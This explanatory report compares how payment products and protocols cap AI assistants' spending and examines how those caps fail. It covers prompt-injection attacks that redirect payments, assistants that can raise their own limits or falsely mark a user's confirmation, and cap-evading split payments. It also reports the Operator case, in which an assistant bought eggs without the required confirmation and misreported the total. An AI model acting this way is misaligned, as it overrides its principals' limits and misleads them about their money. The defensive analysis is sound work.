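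Ramp is more cautious about bills. An assistant can draft a bill, submit it and approve it on behalf of a user whose approval is due next, but it can't schedule or release the payment. The payment may still go out automatically, depending on the company's settings, if the bill already has payment details and a date and the assistant gives the last approval needed. Ramp's investment account functions only report information such as balances and earnings, so its position on investment matches the shop's.

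### Mercury relies on caps

Mercury, which provides business accounts and cards, launched its own agent cards in August 2026. Mercury's *Agent cards* suggests using them for online advertising, software subscriptions, developer tools, flights, payments to suppliers, and charges for using other companies' software through an API, the interface that programs use to connect to it. These uses include all three of the shop's permitted payment types, and Mercury names no blocked ones.

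Sources differ on whether Mercury's customers can restrict the type of purchase. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), the company controls the budget, eligible merchants and spending categories. Mercury's setup steps, however, include only the kind of card, a nickname and a daily, weekly or monthly limit, and Mercury promises "more granular capabilities" later. The other restrictions may come from a wider budgeting system that Mercury launched alongside the cards, which CFOtech US says can restrict spending by merchant name or category code.

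A card's nickname does not restrict what it can buy. Mercury gives "Ad-buying agent card" as an example of a nickname. Without a merchant restriction, an assistant could use a card with that name and a $1,500 limit to buy $1,500 of gift cards.

Mercury is stricter about who controls the cap. Only a person using its website or mobile app can create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it. An assistant can create ordinary virtual cards through Mercury's API, but it can't see their numbers, so it can't use them at a checkout. Mason writes in *Vault API* that the aim is "ringfencing your total exposure" to the agent cards that a customer has handed over. If the shop's owners made one card for each of their three budgets, the assistant could never spend more than the three limits combined, even if someone tricked it.

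Other companies let the assistant adjust the limit. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* describes a connection between the assistant Claude and Privacy.com, which provides virtual cards. Through it, Claude can create a card, read its number, unpause it and change its spending limit. If Claude can change the limit without asking, the limit protects the user only as far as Claude can be trusted not to raise it.

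Ramp takes a middle position, allowing an assistant to raise a limit if the user's current message clearly asks for it. Ramp specifies that a declined payment doesn't count as permission. But part of the safeguard is a true-or-false field where the assistant reports whether the user confirmed the increase. An assistant acting on planted instructions might enter "true" without the user's confirmation, though the increase would still require a user with permission to raise limits.

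### Meow lets the customer allow transfers

Meow, which offers business accounts through a partner bank, lets an assistant make wire and Automated Clearing House (ACH) payments as well as card payments. Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (July 27, 2026) describes switches that let the customer turn abilities on or off, and caps for each assistant, each card and the whole account. The tightest cap applies, so a card with a $5,000 monthly limit keeps that limit even if the account can spend $100,000 a day.

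Meow's *Spend Controls for AI Agents* adds approval ladders, under which larger payments need more approval. It argues that an assistant with a limit of $200 per payment and $2,000 a month "cannot move your payroll to a stranger". That is true of a $20,000 payroll, but the assistant could still send the stranger $200 ten times a month. The limits reduce the possible loss but don't stop payments to an untrustworthy recipient.

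An assistant can also issue new Meow cards if the relevant switch is on. One suggested use is giving a contractor a single-use card for a particular kind of expense. This goes further than buying something for the principal because the assistant passes some of its authority to another person. The American model law on powers of attorney requires the principal to grant that power expressly, and Meow's switch serves a similar purpose.

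Meow lets customers set an allowlist of merchant codes, the reverse of Ramp's approach. In its example, a card for software subscriptions has a $5,000 monthly cap and works only at merchants with code 5734 (software stores) or, in some cases, 5045 (computers and related equipment). The card would not work for the photo-editing tool if the tool's seller had code 5817 or 7372.

Either kind of list can omit a code, but an omission from an allowlist like Meow's does less harm. The assistant fails to buy some software, and the owners can add the code. If a blocklist omits a code, as Ramp's does for money transfer, the owners may not find out until the money is gone.

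Like Meow, Stripe permits transfers. Its *Treasury for agents* offers functions for setting up recipients and transferring funds, and has the user approve sensitive movements of money.

### Visa's arrangement with ChatGPT

The products above are for businesses, but Visa's connection with ChatGPT, announced on June 10, 2026, is for consumers and could work at any merchant that accepts Visa. Ortutay and Sweet report that its safeguards include spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants. They don't mention a default limit or any prohibited types of purchase. The bank that issued the card may have its own restrictions, but a user couldn't learn from the announcement whether ChatGPT may buy a gift card.

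Visa expects people to approve most purchases themselves at first. Jack Forestell, its chief product and strategy officer, suggested that after a thousand approvals, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" The agent's authority to buy without approval would then depend on the user's habit of approving its purchases. A thousand sensible purchases of groceries and headphones would be good evidence that the agent can be trusted to buy another pair of headphones, but much weaker evidence that it can be trusted with a first purchase of cryptocurrency.

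Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* is similarly simple, with two settings, one for whether the user approves each purchase and one for the monthly limit. Neither depends on what the agent is buying.

### Wallets built for sending money

The shop's rule against transfers would block every payment from a stablecoin wallet, because each one is a transfer from one address to another. The owners can still limit how much the assistant sends and to whom.

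Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers wallets that let customers set daily or monthly limits on outgoing transfers and x402 payments, as well as allowlists and blocklists of addresses. The only fixed prohibition Circle describes is on transactions with sanctioned people and organisations.

Circle promotes some uses that the shop's owners would forbid. Its examples include subscriptions and flights, but also autonomous trading, such as buying a fixed amount of an asset at regular intervals. It treats investment as a matter of budget, advising customers to start with small amounts and commit only money they are "comfortable spending".

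The spending limits are in USDC, though the wallets also hold other tokens, including ether. Circle doesn't specify whether sending ether counts towards the limit. If it doesn't, an assistant with a $100 limit could lose far more than $100 from a wallet that also holds ether. An owner could avoid the problem by keeping a small amount of USDC in the wallet and no other tokens.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, plans a narrower product. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper describes an account wallet for a person and "virtual wallets" for that person's agents. The owner will set each agent's allowance, maximum payment and list of permitted payees, and an agent that needs more will have to ask a human. When Papper wrote, customers could reserve a name for their wallet but couldn't yet pay with it.

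These wallets are meant for small purchases of data, content and software services from sellers that accept x402. Papper argues that tight caps give agents more freedom, since an owner has less reason to worry about an agent with $10 than one with $1,000. An agent can compare many services with $10 if each costs a few cents to try. The argument fits the shop's computing budget well but its advertising poorly, because $10 buys very little advertising.

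### How the boundaries compare

In this table, "none given" means that the provider's material, or the news report in Visa's case, doesn't mention a limit. There may be unpublished limits.

| Product and date | Payments allowed | Payments blocked | Default cap | Who may change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp agent card, July 2026 | One-off online purchases | Thirteen merchant codes; recurring and metered charges | Exists, but amount unpublished | Ramp for the overall ceiling; for a fund, permitted users or an assistant they ask |
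| Ramp x402 wallet, November 2026 | Purchases from sellers that accept x402 | None given | None given | Not specified |
| Mercury agent card, August 2026 | Card purchases; suggested uses include software, advertising and APIs | None given | None; a person sets one | Only a person, in the app or on the website |
| Meow account, July 2026 | Card purchases, wires and ACH, if switched on | Whatever the customer chooses | None given | The customer, through the dashboard or API |
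| Visa in ChatGPT, June 2026 | Potentially anything from a merchant that accepts Visa | None given | None given | Not specified |
| Circle agent wallet, undated | Transfers, x402 purchases and trading | Sanctioned parties; addresses the customer blocks | None given | The customer |
| Cloudflare virtual wallet, planned | Software services, data and content | Payees outside the customer's list | None given | The owner of the account wallet |

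All these providers except Visa explicitly say an assistant may buy software services or computing, although Ramp's card can't yet handle much of the billing for these purchases. Spending limits are common, but no provider publishes a default amount (Meow's $5,000 and Cloudflare's $10 are only examples), so customers get very little help choosing a sensible cap.

Current products differ most on transfers. Ramp's card can't make bank transfers, and Ramp doesn't let the assistant release bill payments. Meow allows transfers if the customer turns them on, and Circle treats them as the normal way to pay. Much of this difference comes from what each company sells. A card company can leave out transfers without losing much, while a wallet that couldn't send money would be useless. The differences are therefore poor evidence that anyone has measured which payments are safe.

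A smaller uncertainty is whether an assistant can change a card's monthly cap. Meow says that customers can adjust the cap through the dashboard or the API, and an assistant may have access to the API. Meow also says that an assistant can't extend the dates on a time-limited card, but it doesn't say the same about the cap. The owners would want to find out before relying on it.

By default, no product in the table allows and blocks exactly the payments the shop's owners want. The owners could get fairly close with three Mercury cards, one for each budget, if they can restrict each card to named merchants. They would also have to keep the assistant from using their bank login or any wallet. But all three cards would probably need to allow payments to Google, so the assistant could still pay for advertising with the computing card.

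## How is a limit enforced when the assistant pays?

The shop's owners could write "never make a transfer" in their assistant's instructions, and the assistant would usually comply. They could also put the rule somewhere the assistant can't change it: in the software that passes on its requests, in the payment credential, or with the issuer or wallet that releases the money.

| Where the rule sits | How it stops transfers | How it can fail |
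|---|---|---|
| The assistant's instructions | The instructions forbid transfers | The AI model misreads them, or planted text overrides them |
| Software that passes on requests | The software rejects every request for a transfer | The assistant has another way to reach the bank |
| The payment credential | The assistant has a card but no bank login | Someone later gives it a login, or it buys something cash-like with the card |
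| The issuer or wallet | The issuer declines money-transfer merchants, or the wallet refuses unlisted addresses | The issuer sees only payments on its own card, and a merchant's code can mislead |

An instruction is the weakest of these because the AI model that has to follow it also reads web pages and emails, which may contain planted text. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites tests by the security company Gray Swan in which all 13 leading models sometimes obeyed planted instructions. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

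A check outside the model can stop an attack even after the attacker has fooled the model. Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's request directly into the assistant's work, as if the model had already been fooled. In a simulated bank, attempts to send money to the attacker succeeded 75% of the time without the outside checks and never with them. Attempts to alter a scheduled payment succeeded 87.5% of the time without the checks and 12.5% with them.

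The checks also reduced how many legitimate tasks were completed. In separate tests on the same simulated bank, an assistant completed 68.8% of its users' tasks without the checks. With them, it completed 58.8% when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and 50% when the system refused those actions.

### Giving the assistant nothing to transfer with

The strongest way to withhold transfers is to give the assistant no bank login, access token or wallet key. Muruaga likewise argues that an agent that can't send email can't leak documents that way, whatever text it reads. The shop also doesn't have to work out a payment's purpose to decide whether it counts as a transfer, because the assistant can't send the bank any requests.

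The owners would have to check for indirect access too. If the assistant uses their web browser, their bank password may be saved there. If it can read their email, it might be able to reset the password. A single key to a business account may give access to both cards and transfers.

Withholding the credential would also force the owners to pay the advertising agency themselves, because the agency accepts only bank transfers. The assistant would still have a card, which it could use to buy gift cards and other cash-like items unless something blocks those purchases.

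### A card purchase under Stripe's controls

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards with rules attached that a business can create for its AI agents. These are tools for software developers, so a two-person shop would more likely get such a card through its assistant's provider than set one up itself. Suppose the shop's assistant is about to use one to pay for the $30-a-month photo-editing tool.

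Someone first creates a virtual card and sets its limits. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, these can include an allowlist or blocklist of merchant categories, and caps on each payment or on total spending over a period such as a month. Unlike the providers compared earlier, Stripe publishes its defaults. A new card with no cap gets a $500 daily limit, and a $10,000 ceiling applies to each payment.

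A cap on one category doesn't block spending in others. If the owners set only a monthly limit of $1,500 on advertising, the assistant could still use the card to buy jewellery, up to $10,000 at a time. To prevent this, the owners need a category list as well as a cap.

The assistant then enters the card details at the seller's checkout, and the seller's request goes to Stripe. Stripe first checks the request against the category list and the caps. If the request breaks any of them, Stripe declines it without consulting anyone.

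If the request passes, Stripe can ask the business's own software for a decision. It sends the amount, the merchant's name, code and location, and any notes the business attached to the card. An ordinary card request doesn't show what the payment is for, and the notes partly make up for that. For example, the business could note the approved merchant's name on a card created for one task, and its software could decline requests from any other merchant.

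The approval software has two seconds to answer a payment request. Owners can't realistically decide that fast, so they would have to approve the purchase before the assistant gets the card. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* explains that if no answer arrives in time, Stripe approves or declines according to the business's settings. Choosing to decline prevents unchecked payments from going through when the software fails. If a business has no approval software, Stripe approves any request it has no reason to refuse.

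A single-use card cancels itself once the payment goes through. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* lets a business choose how many payments a card allows, so the owners could allow twelve monthly payments for a year of the photo-editing tool. If they forgot about the subscription, Stripe would decline the thirteenth. Charges of up to $1, which sellers use to test a card, don't count towards the total unless the seller collects the money.

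Spending can still go a little over these limits. Stripe warns that its running totals can be up to 30 seconds behind. If the assistant has spent $1,400 of a $1,500 budget and makes five $100 payments within that time, all five might go through, for a total of $1,900. The business's own software could guard against this by declining unusually frequent payments.

The final charge can also exceed the approved amount, because sellers may add tips or fees later. In one of Stripe's examples, a $75 approval becomes a $92 charge. Some sellers collect money without requesting approval, and card network rules require Stripe to process these "force posts". In another of its examples, a $5 force post goes through on a single-use card that was automatically canceled after a $15 purchase.

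As with Privacy.com's cards, the larger risk is that the assistant might be able to edit its own limits. A business can change a card's controls at any time through Stripe's API, and can also let an agent create new cards. Owners should therefore not give the assistant the API key that controls its cards.

### Four payments, two lists

Suppose the owners consider two versions of the category list. The allowlist contains codes 7311 (advertising), 7372 (programming and data processing), 5734 (software stores) and 5817 (software sold as digital goods). The blocklist contains 6211 (securities brokers), 4829 (money transfers), 6540 (stored-value cards), and 6012 and 6051, which cover cryptocurrency and similar purchases.

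| Payment | Merchant's code | What the owners want | Allowlist | Blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 advertising bill | 7311 | Allow | Approves | Approves |
| $500 brokerage deposit | 6211 | Withhold | Declines | Declines |
| $100 supermarket gift card | 5411 | Withhold | Declines | **Approves** |
| $120 cloud computing bill | 7399 | Allow | **Declines** | Approves |

Each list gives one wrong result, shown in bold. The blocklist allows the gift card because the supermarket has the code for grocery stores. An MCC describes the merchant's business, so the code is 5411 whether the assistant buys a gift card or a bag of rice.

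The owners could add code 5411 to the blocklist, since the shop doesn't need groceries. But department stores, discount stores and online marketplaces also sell gift cards, and each type of store has its own code in Checkout.com's *Merchant category codes*. The allowlist has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If a software store with code 5734 also sold gift cards, either list would let the assistant buy them.

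The allowlist declines the cloud bill because the seller has an unexpected code, 7399, which Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* defines as a catch-all for business services that don't fit elsewhere. If nobody pays the bill, the provider might shut down the shop's servers. Adding 7399 to the allowlist would let the payment through, but it would also allow payments to distributors of cosmetics and perfume, which have the same code.

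Both lists stop the brokerage deposit, but only if the assistant pays by card. To stop a bank transfer to the same broker, the owners would have to rely on the assistant not having the credentials to make one.

Card companies often combine codes into named groups, which can introduce more mistakes. In the Alaska Department of Administration's *USBank MCC Group Listing* (2024), US Bank's "Office Service" group includes securities brokers and insurance. A business that allowed this group could unintentionally allow the brokerage deposit. Float's "Advertising" group includes companies that sell insurance and travel by direct marketing.

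EZ-Link's *Wallet Milestone Challenge 2.0 Qualifying MCC List* (2025) puts programming and software sold as digital goods under "Gaming". The list is for a rewards promotion, not spending limits, but it shows that it may be hard to tell from a group's name which codes it includes.

For a shop with a few regular suppliers, a list of named merchants would avoid most of these problems. Stripe is testing controls based on merchant identity numbers, but only some customers can use them.

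### Checks before a wallet signs

A stablecoin wallet has no card issuer that can decline a payment, so a limit has to take effect before the wallet signs the payment. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes software that applies eight checks to each request: the size of the payment, the time, the recipient's address, the blockchain, the kind of transaction, whether the recipient is new, the balance that would remain, and the overall budget. A request that fails goes to the owner for approval. Raising a spending limit requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint.

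Wang's software reads the amount and recipient from the transaction it is about to sign and ignores the assistant's description of it. Otherwise, a manipulated assistant could get a $5,000 payment to a stranger past the limit by describing it as a $5 payment to a regular supplier.

Wang writes that the guarantee is void if the assistant can call the signing function directly. The assistant must also be unable to write to the storage that holds the limits and running totals.

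Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically, while blocking or querying no more than 5% of legitimate ones. These figures are hypotheses with a plan for testing them, so they aren't yet evidence that the checks work.

### Signed limits in Google's protocol

Card and wallet limits are held by the company that enforces them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to attach the limit to the purchase, so that the seller and the payment companies can all check it. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

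AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two kinds of signed mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the assistant may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network if there is one, and the "credential provider", which is the company that supplies the payment details.

If the owners are present, they see the final order and approve it on a screen that no AI model controls. If they want the assistant to buy something later without them, they approve "open" mandates, which contain conditions. The assistant then finds a product, the merchant signs the order, and the assistant signs "closed" mandates for that order.

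The open mandates include the assistant's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the matching private key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the order, which is a short code calculated from the order's contents. If someone tried to use the mandate for a different order, the codes wouldn't match.

Owners can sign the open mandates with their own key, but AP2 also accepts a signature from the assistant's provider if the companies checking it trust that provider. The owners then depend on the provider to record what they approved. They also have to read the conditions carefully, because the assistant drafts them.

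AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines ten kinds of condition. Two apply to the order: which merchants and which items are acceptable. The other eight apply to the payment:

- permitted payees
- permitted payment methods
- permitted payment initiation services, which start bank payments for a customer
- the range of amounts for one payment
- a total budget
- how often the assistant may pay
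- the dates on which it may pay
- which checkout mandate the payment belongs to

The owners could express most of their advertising rule this way. They would name two advertising platforms as payees and the shop's card as the payment method, then set a maximum of $300 per payment, a budget of $1,500 and a closing date at the end of the month. AP2 has no condition for purpose or merchant category, so the owners could list the photo-editing tool by its item number but couldn't specify subscriptions as a category. Developers can define new conditions if they specify how to check them.

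Developers also need to be careful with units. AP2 defines the limits for a single payment in cents, but the example below the definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company wrote a $300 limit as 30,000 cents and another read the number as dollars, the limit would become $30,000.

The merchant must check the order against the checkout mandate before completing the sale. The credential provider must check the payment mandate before releasing any payment details. The payment processor must then check that those details are for this order. Ordinary software must do these checks, even at a company that uses AI models for other work, because AP2 assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection and treats every AI model as a potential attacker.

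This arrangement is strong because the assistant has nothing to pay with until its request passes. AP2 is less strict about using the same open mandate twice. It forbids the assistant from presenting the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but payment companies may reject overlapping attempts and don't have to. AP2 therefore relies on good behaviour from the assistant, which it otherwise treats as a possible attacker.

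UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a standard for orders between assistants and sellers, activates the protocol's mandates only if both the seller and the assistant's platform support them. If the shop's assistant also had an ordinary card number, it could buy without a mandate from any seller that doesn't support mandates.

### The shirt that nobody approved

In August 2026, *Fortune* republished Luitel's (2026) *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, with a headline describing Google's records as "no help" when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. Luitel imagines someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the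 charge to the task.

The purchase goes through because the user gave the agent general access to the retailer weeks earlier. The retailer sees a valid access token and cannot know about today's instruction.

Luitel proposes giving each job a random identifier, called a task reference, that would appear in every company's records. The provider would convert the user's request into specific limits, show them to the user for approval, and sign a record linking the limits to the reference. The retailer would check the proposed purchase against that record at checkout, so a ban on buying would stop the order even if the agent had a valid token.

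The headline is harsher than the article. Luitel accepts that AP2 meets some of these requirements, and objects mainly that it doesn't settle who bears a loss, how long companies must keep their records, or how anyone retrieves them later. Besides keeping records for a later dispute, AP2 requires the merchant to refuse an order that breaks the user's conditions. If the retailer had insisted on a mandate, the agent would have had no mandate for buying a shirt.

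But a retailer that accepts an ordinary token wouldn't ask for a mandate or check a task reference. Luitel's remedy therefore has the same gap as AP2 until most sellers adopt it. In the meantime, the shop's owners can get much of the benefit by giving the assistant a card only after they approve a purchase. An assistant that is comparing photo-editing tools doesn't need a card, though withholding one only helps if the seller has no saved card to charge.

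### The shop's rules as Mandato grants

Software between the assistant and all its tools can also enforce a rule, whether or not sellers cooperate. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes such a system for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. The assistant sends each request to a proxy, which forwards it only if a signed mandate permits it. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the assistant can't bypass it.

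Each mandate contains a set of grants, written as

**g = (τ, Π, κ, q)**

Here τ is the tool that the assistant may use, and Π is a set of constraints on request details, such as the payee or the amount. The oversight class κ is *auto* (proceed), *confirm* (ask a person) or *forbid* (refuse). The optional quota q limits how often the assistant may use the grant or how much it may spend in total.

The shop's rules might look like this, with a new mandate each month:

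| Grant | τ | Π | κ | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁, known subscriptions | Card payment | Payee is one of four named software sellers; at most $50 | auto | $150 |
| g₂, advertising | Card payment | Payee is Google or Meta; at most $300 | auto | $1,500 |
| g₃, computing | Card payment | Payee is Google or a named AI company; at most $100 | auto | $800 |
| g₄, anything else small | Card payment | At most $50 | confirm | $50 |
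| g₅, transfers | Bank transfer | None | forbid | None |
| g₆, investment | Share purchase | None | forbid | None |

If the photo-editing tool's seller isn't one of the four in g₁, the $30 purchase matches only g₄, and the proxy prompts the owners. The first and fourth quotas add up to the $200 the owners allow for subscriptions.

The proxy permits a request if any matching grant is *auto*. If none is *auto* but at least one is *confirm*, it asks a person. It refuses all other requests. The last two rows therefore don't change what the assistant can do, because the proxy would refuse transfers and share purchases without them.

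Because of this order, the owners could not stop card payments to Meta by adding a grant that forbids them. By Racioppi's formula, the proxy would still permit the payments because they also match g₂. The owners would have to remove Meta from g₂ instead.

Listing Google in both g₂ and g₃ causes another problem. Once the assistant has used up the advertising quota, a $100 advertising payment to Google no longer matches g₂ but still matches g₃. The assistant could therefore spend up to $2,300 on Google advertising, $800 more than the owners intended.

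Adding a "purpose" field to the request wouldn't solve this, because the assistant would fill it in. Mandato lets a mandate declare a purpose, but the proxy only copies it into the records. A better solution would be to constrain something Google assigns, such as a separate billing account for each service.

The constraints are deliberately simple, mostly exact matches, lists and numerical ranges, so that anyone can see why the proxy made a decision. No AI model takes part in the decision. Racioppi acknowledges that the system can't stop a bad purchase that satisfies every constraint. Mandato is still being built, and the paper includes a plan for measuring its speed and reliability but no results.

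### When one assistant hires another

Suppose the shop's assistant has spent $1,200 of its $1,500 advertising budget and hires another agent to make a $100 video. Muruaga gives a method for working out how much spending authority to pass on to that agent.

An agent's authority is a scope S = (R, A, D, X), made up of the resources it may use, the actions it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform together. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both of them combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

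**S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

The second agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but is subject to every prohibition in either. If the shop's assistant may buy from two advertising platforms and a stock-photo site, and a video agent's role normally covers stock photos and music, the video agent may buy only stock photos. It can't buy music because the assistant had no authority to do so.

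Money already spent has to carry over too. If the video agent receives the $1,500 cap with a new running total, the two agents' combined spending could reach $3,000. If its total starts at the $1,200 already spent, it has at most $300 left, and lowering its cap to $1,300 leaves the $100 it needs.

Muruaga's budget covers things like irreversible actions and computing costs rather than purchases, but the arithmetic is the same. The paper proves that the potential damage can't grow from one agent to the next along a chain, provided each agent inherits the amount that previous agents have used. The software made the expected decision in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps.

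That proof concerns each agent's position in a chain, so it doesn't by itself limit the combined spending of several agents working at the same time. If the assistant hired two video agents at once and gave each the remaining $300, together they could spend $600. To stay within $300, they would need a shared running total.

Separate limits for each payee create a similar problem. Dakota's payment product, which uses mandates for agents, gives each payee its own budget by default, so adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee.

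Other systems don't fully specify how limits apply when one agent delegates to another. In Mandato, an agent can pass on only the grants it holds and can't change *confirm* to *auto*, but Racioppi lists how to handle quotas under delegation as an open question. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves out delegation between agents. Luitel would require the second agent to keep the original task reference and stay within the original limit, but doesn't explain how companies would add up spending by several agents.

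With Stripe's cards, the issuer can total the spending, because a limit on a cardholder applies across all of that cardholder's cards. The owners could set a $1,500 monthly limit for one cardholder, then give the assistant one of that cardholder's cards and each video agent another with a $100 limit. Apart from the small leaks described earlier, the agents together could spend no more than $1,500 a month, however many the assistant hired.

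## How can an assistant keep to its limits and still misspend?

An assistant can stay under every cap, pay only permitted merchants and still waste its principal's money. This can happen in four main ways, shown here with examples from the online shop.

| Failure | Example | Why the limits don't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted purchase that the owners didn't want | The assistant buys a second photo-editing tool | The seller, amount and category are all acceptable |
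| Small payments that defeat the purpose of a cap | It buys a $200 set of design templates in four $50 parts | Each part is small enough to need no approval |
| A permitted purchase that works like a forbidden payment | It buys a $100 gift card and sends the code to a stranger | The issuer sees only a purchase from a shop |
| Deception by a seller or by planted text | It pays twice for the same month of software | The extra charge looks like an ordinary one |

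Deception can also cause the other three failures. For example, planted text might persuade the assistant to buy the gift card.

### Purchases that the owners didn't want

Suppose the owners approve the renewal of their photo-editing tool at $30 a month, but the assistant finds a rival tool for $22. The rival fits the budget, but the owners never agreed to buy it. They might have a good reason to keep their current tool, such as years of saved projects that the rival can't open. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a company's approval of a renewal with a named supplier doesn't cover a cheaper quote from another seller, even if the card's limit would allow it.

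| What the assistant buys | Within the $200 monthly cap? | Covered by the approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool at $30 a month | Yes | Yes |
| The rival's tool at $22 a month | Yes | No |
| The same tool at $180 for a year, paid in advance | Yes | No |
| The same tool after a price rise to $36 a month | Yes | Unclear |

A card locked to the approved seller would block the rival but not the annual plan. A $30 limit on each payment would block the annual plan as well, but it would also block the renewal if the price rose above $30, even though the owners might have accepted the increase.

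Tests in simulated shops give some idea of how often assistants buy the wrong things. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reports 100 shopping trials for each of eight models that anyone can download. Depending on the model, the cart held exactly the right items in 30% to 57% of trials. The model that most often achieved the shopper's goal did so in 66% of trials but got the cart exactly right in only 49%, and it tended to buy too much.

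Better-known models have made simpler mistakes. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and offered products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. Larger price differences led to fewer mistakes, and the models tested are now old.

Subscriptions are harder to compare because their fees can depend on usage, credits and the length of the contract. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated a market with two subscription sellers and a small AI model as the buyer. The sellers disclosed all their terms, and the buyer could choose either offer or neither. When it also received the correct total price of each offer, it made the best choice 68.57% of the time. In another version, the model wrote out the price calculations, and ordinary software ran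 them and picked the better offer, which raised the figure to 84%.

However, the more accurate buyer wasn't necessarily better off. In Ning's example, a buyer chooses between offers worth 100, 99 and nothing. A buyer that picks the best offer 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise gets 90 on average. One that picks the best offer 80% of the time and the offer worth 99 otherwise averages 99.8.

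Sellers can also adjust their prices to a buyer's weaknesses. Ning calculated which prices and fee descriptions would be profitable against each version of the buyer. In the worst of these outcomes for the buyer, the version with the correct totals gained 53.06 units of value and the calculator version only 32.92. The result is shaky, because repeating the calculation with different samples of the simulated contracts sometimes favoured the calculator. But it suggests that owners should look at what mistakes cost as well as how many the assistant makes.

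An assistant may also lack a basic fact about its principal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals without asking for approval. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already had. A list of his possessions might have prevented this purchase, which no spending limit could have done.

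### The eggs that Operator bought

One of the first well-known mistakes of this kind happened in February 2025, when a Washington Post journalist tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent that could use a web browser. According to the account reprinted by the NZ Herald, he logged it in to grocery delivery services where his credit cards were saved, then asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to another site and bought a dozen for $13.19. With delivery, fees and a tip, the order cost $31.43.

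OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and the company admitted that Operator had failed to do so. But nothing outside Operator enforced that rule. The delivery service had a saved card and a valid order, so it had no reason to refuse. Operator also reported the wrong total, $19.68, so its account of the purchase would have misled the user, who found out from his credit card app.

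Models have since become much better at handling purchases. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 tasks that involved buying data within a budget. The models paid simulated sellers in real stablecoins. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 tasks, with no payment or budget errors.

Yet this doesn't show that a current assistant wouldn't buy the eggs. The models in those tasks had a budget and were supposed to spend it, whereas Operator bought something when asked only to look. A card issued only after the user approves a purchase now protects against that mistake, unless the shop has another card saved.

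Buying the right thing doesn't guarantee a useful result either. Chen and colleagues also gave the models 76 financial research questions and let them pay for live data. In one case, two models bought identical price data for $0.0075 each. GLM 5.3's answer scored 87 out of 100, but GPT-6 Luna's scored zero because the prices it reported failed a required check.

The purchases were also only 0.3% of the total cost, so a cap on them would have covered very little of it. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 on data for each research question, while running the model cost $2.20. If the shop's assistant does research before it buys, the owners should count the cost of running it towards the $800 computing budget.

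### Small payments that add up

*SoK*, the survey of security research on paying agents, argues that a payment can be formally valid and still go against the principal's intent. Payment rules usually judge one transaction at a time, so a series of valid payments can exceed what the principal meant to allow. According to the survey, this can happen through repeating payments, splitting them, or manipulating their timing. Several agents working together could also divide the spending so that each one appears to follow the rules.

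An assistant can get around a $50 limit on each payment by splitting a $200 purchase into four, but splitting doesn't get around a monthly cap. A monthly cap could still let the assistant spend $1,500 on advertising on October 31 and another $1,500 the next day. A limit covering any 30 consecutive days would prevent this. *SoK* perhaps overstates how general the problem is, since many products can already track a running total.

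The survey also argues that a standing authority that made sense in January may continue after the owners' needs have changed, since nobody has to reconsider its purpose before each payment. A payment can also succeed when the seller delivers nothing, because most payment systems check that the money arrived, not that the service was delivered. The survey recommends linking the original intent, the approval, the payment and evidence of delivery in one lasting record, but it reports no experiment on how much money this would save.

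Software that looks for suspicious patterns catches some split payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulated twenty kinds of fraud and error, using prices and settlement data from a real agent payment service. The detection software was set to flag at most about 10% of honest sessions, and it flagged 6.5%. It caught 53% of sessions in which an agent split up payments, 89% of those in which payments gradually increased, and none in which the agent kept changing payees. There were only about 30 sessions of each kind, so the percentages could easily be off by 19 points.

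Repeated payments can also happen by accident. In the simulated traffic, 20.3% of payments failed to settle, agents retried 70% of those, and 65% of the retries led to a second payment for the same thing. At those rates, about 92 of every 1,000 purchases would be paid for twice. Such errors are easy to catch if each request has its own identifier. A simple check for duplicate charges flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice without any fraud. Without an identifier, a mistaken second payment looks the same as a deliberate repeat purchase.

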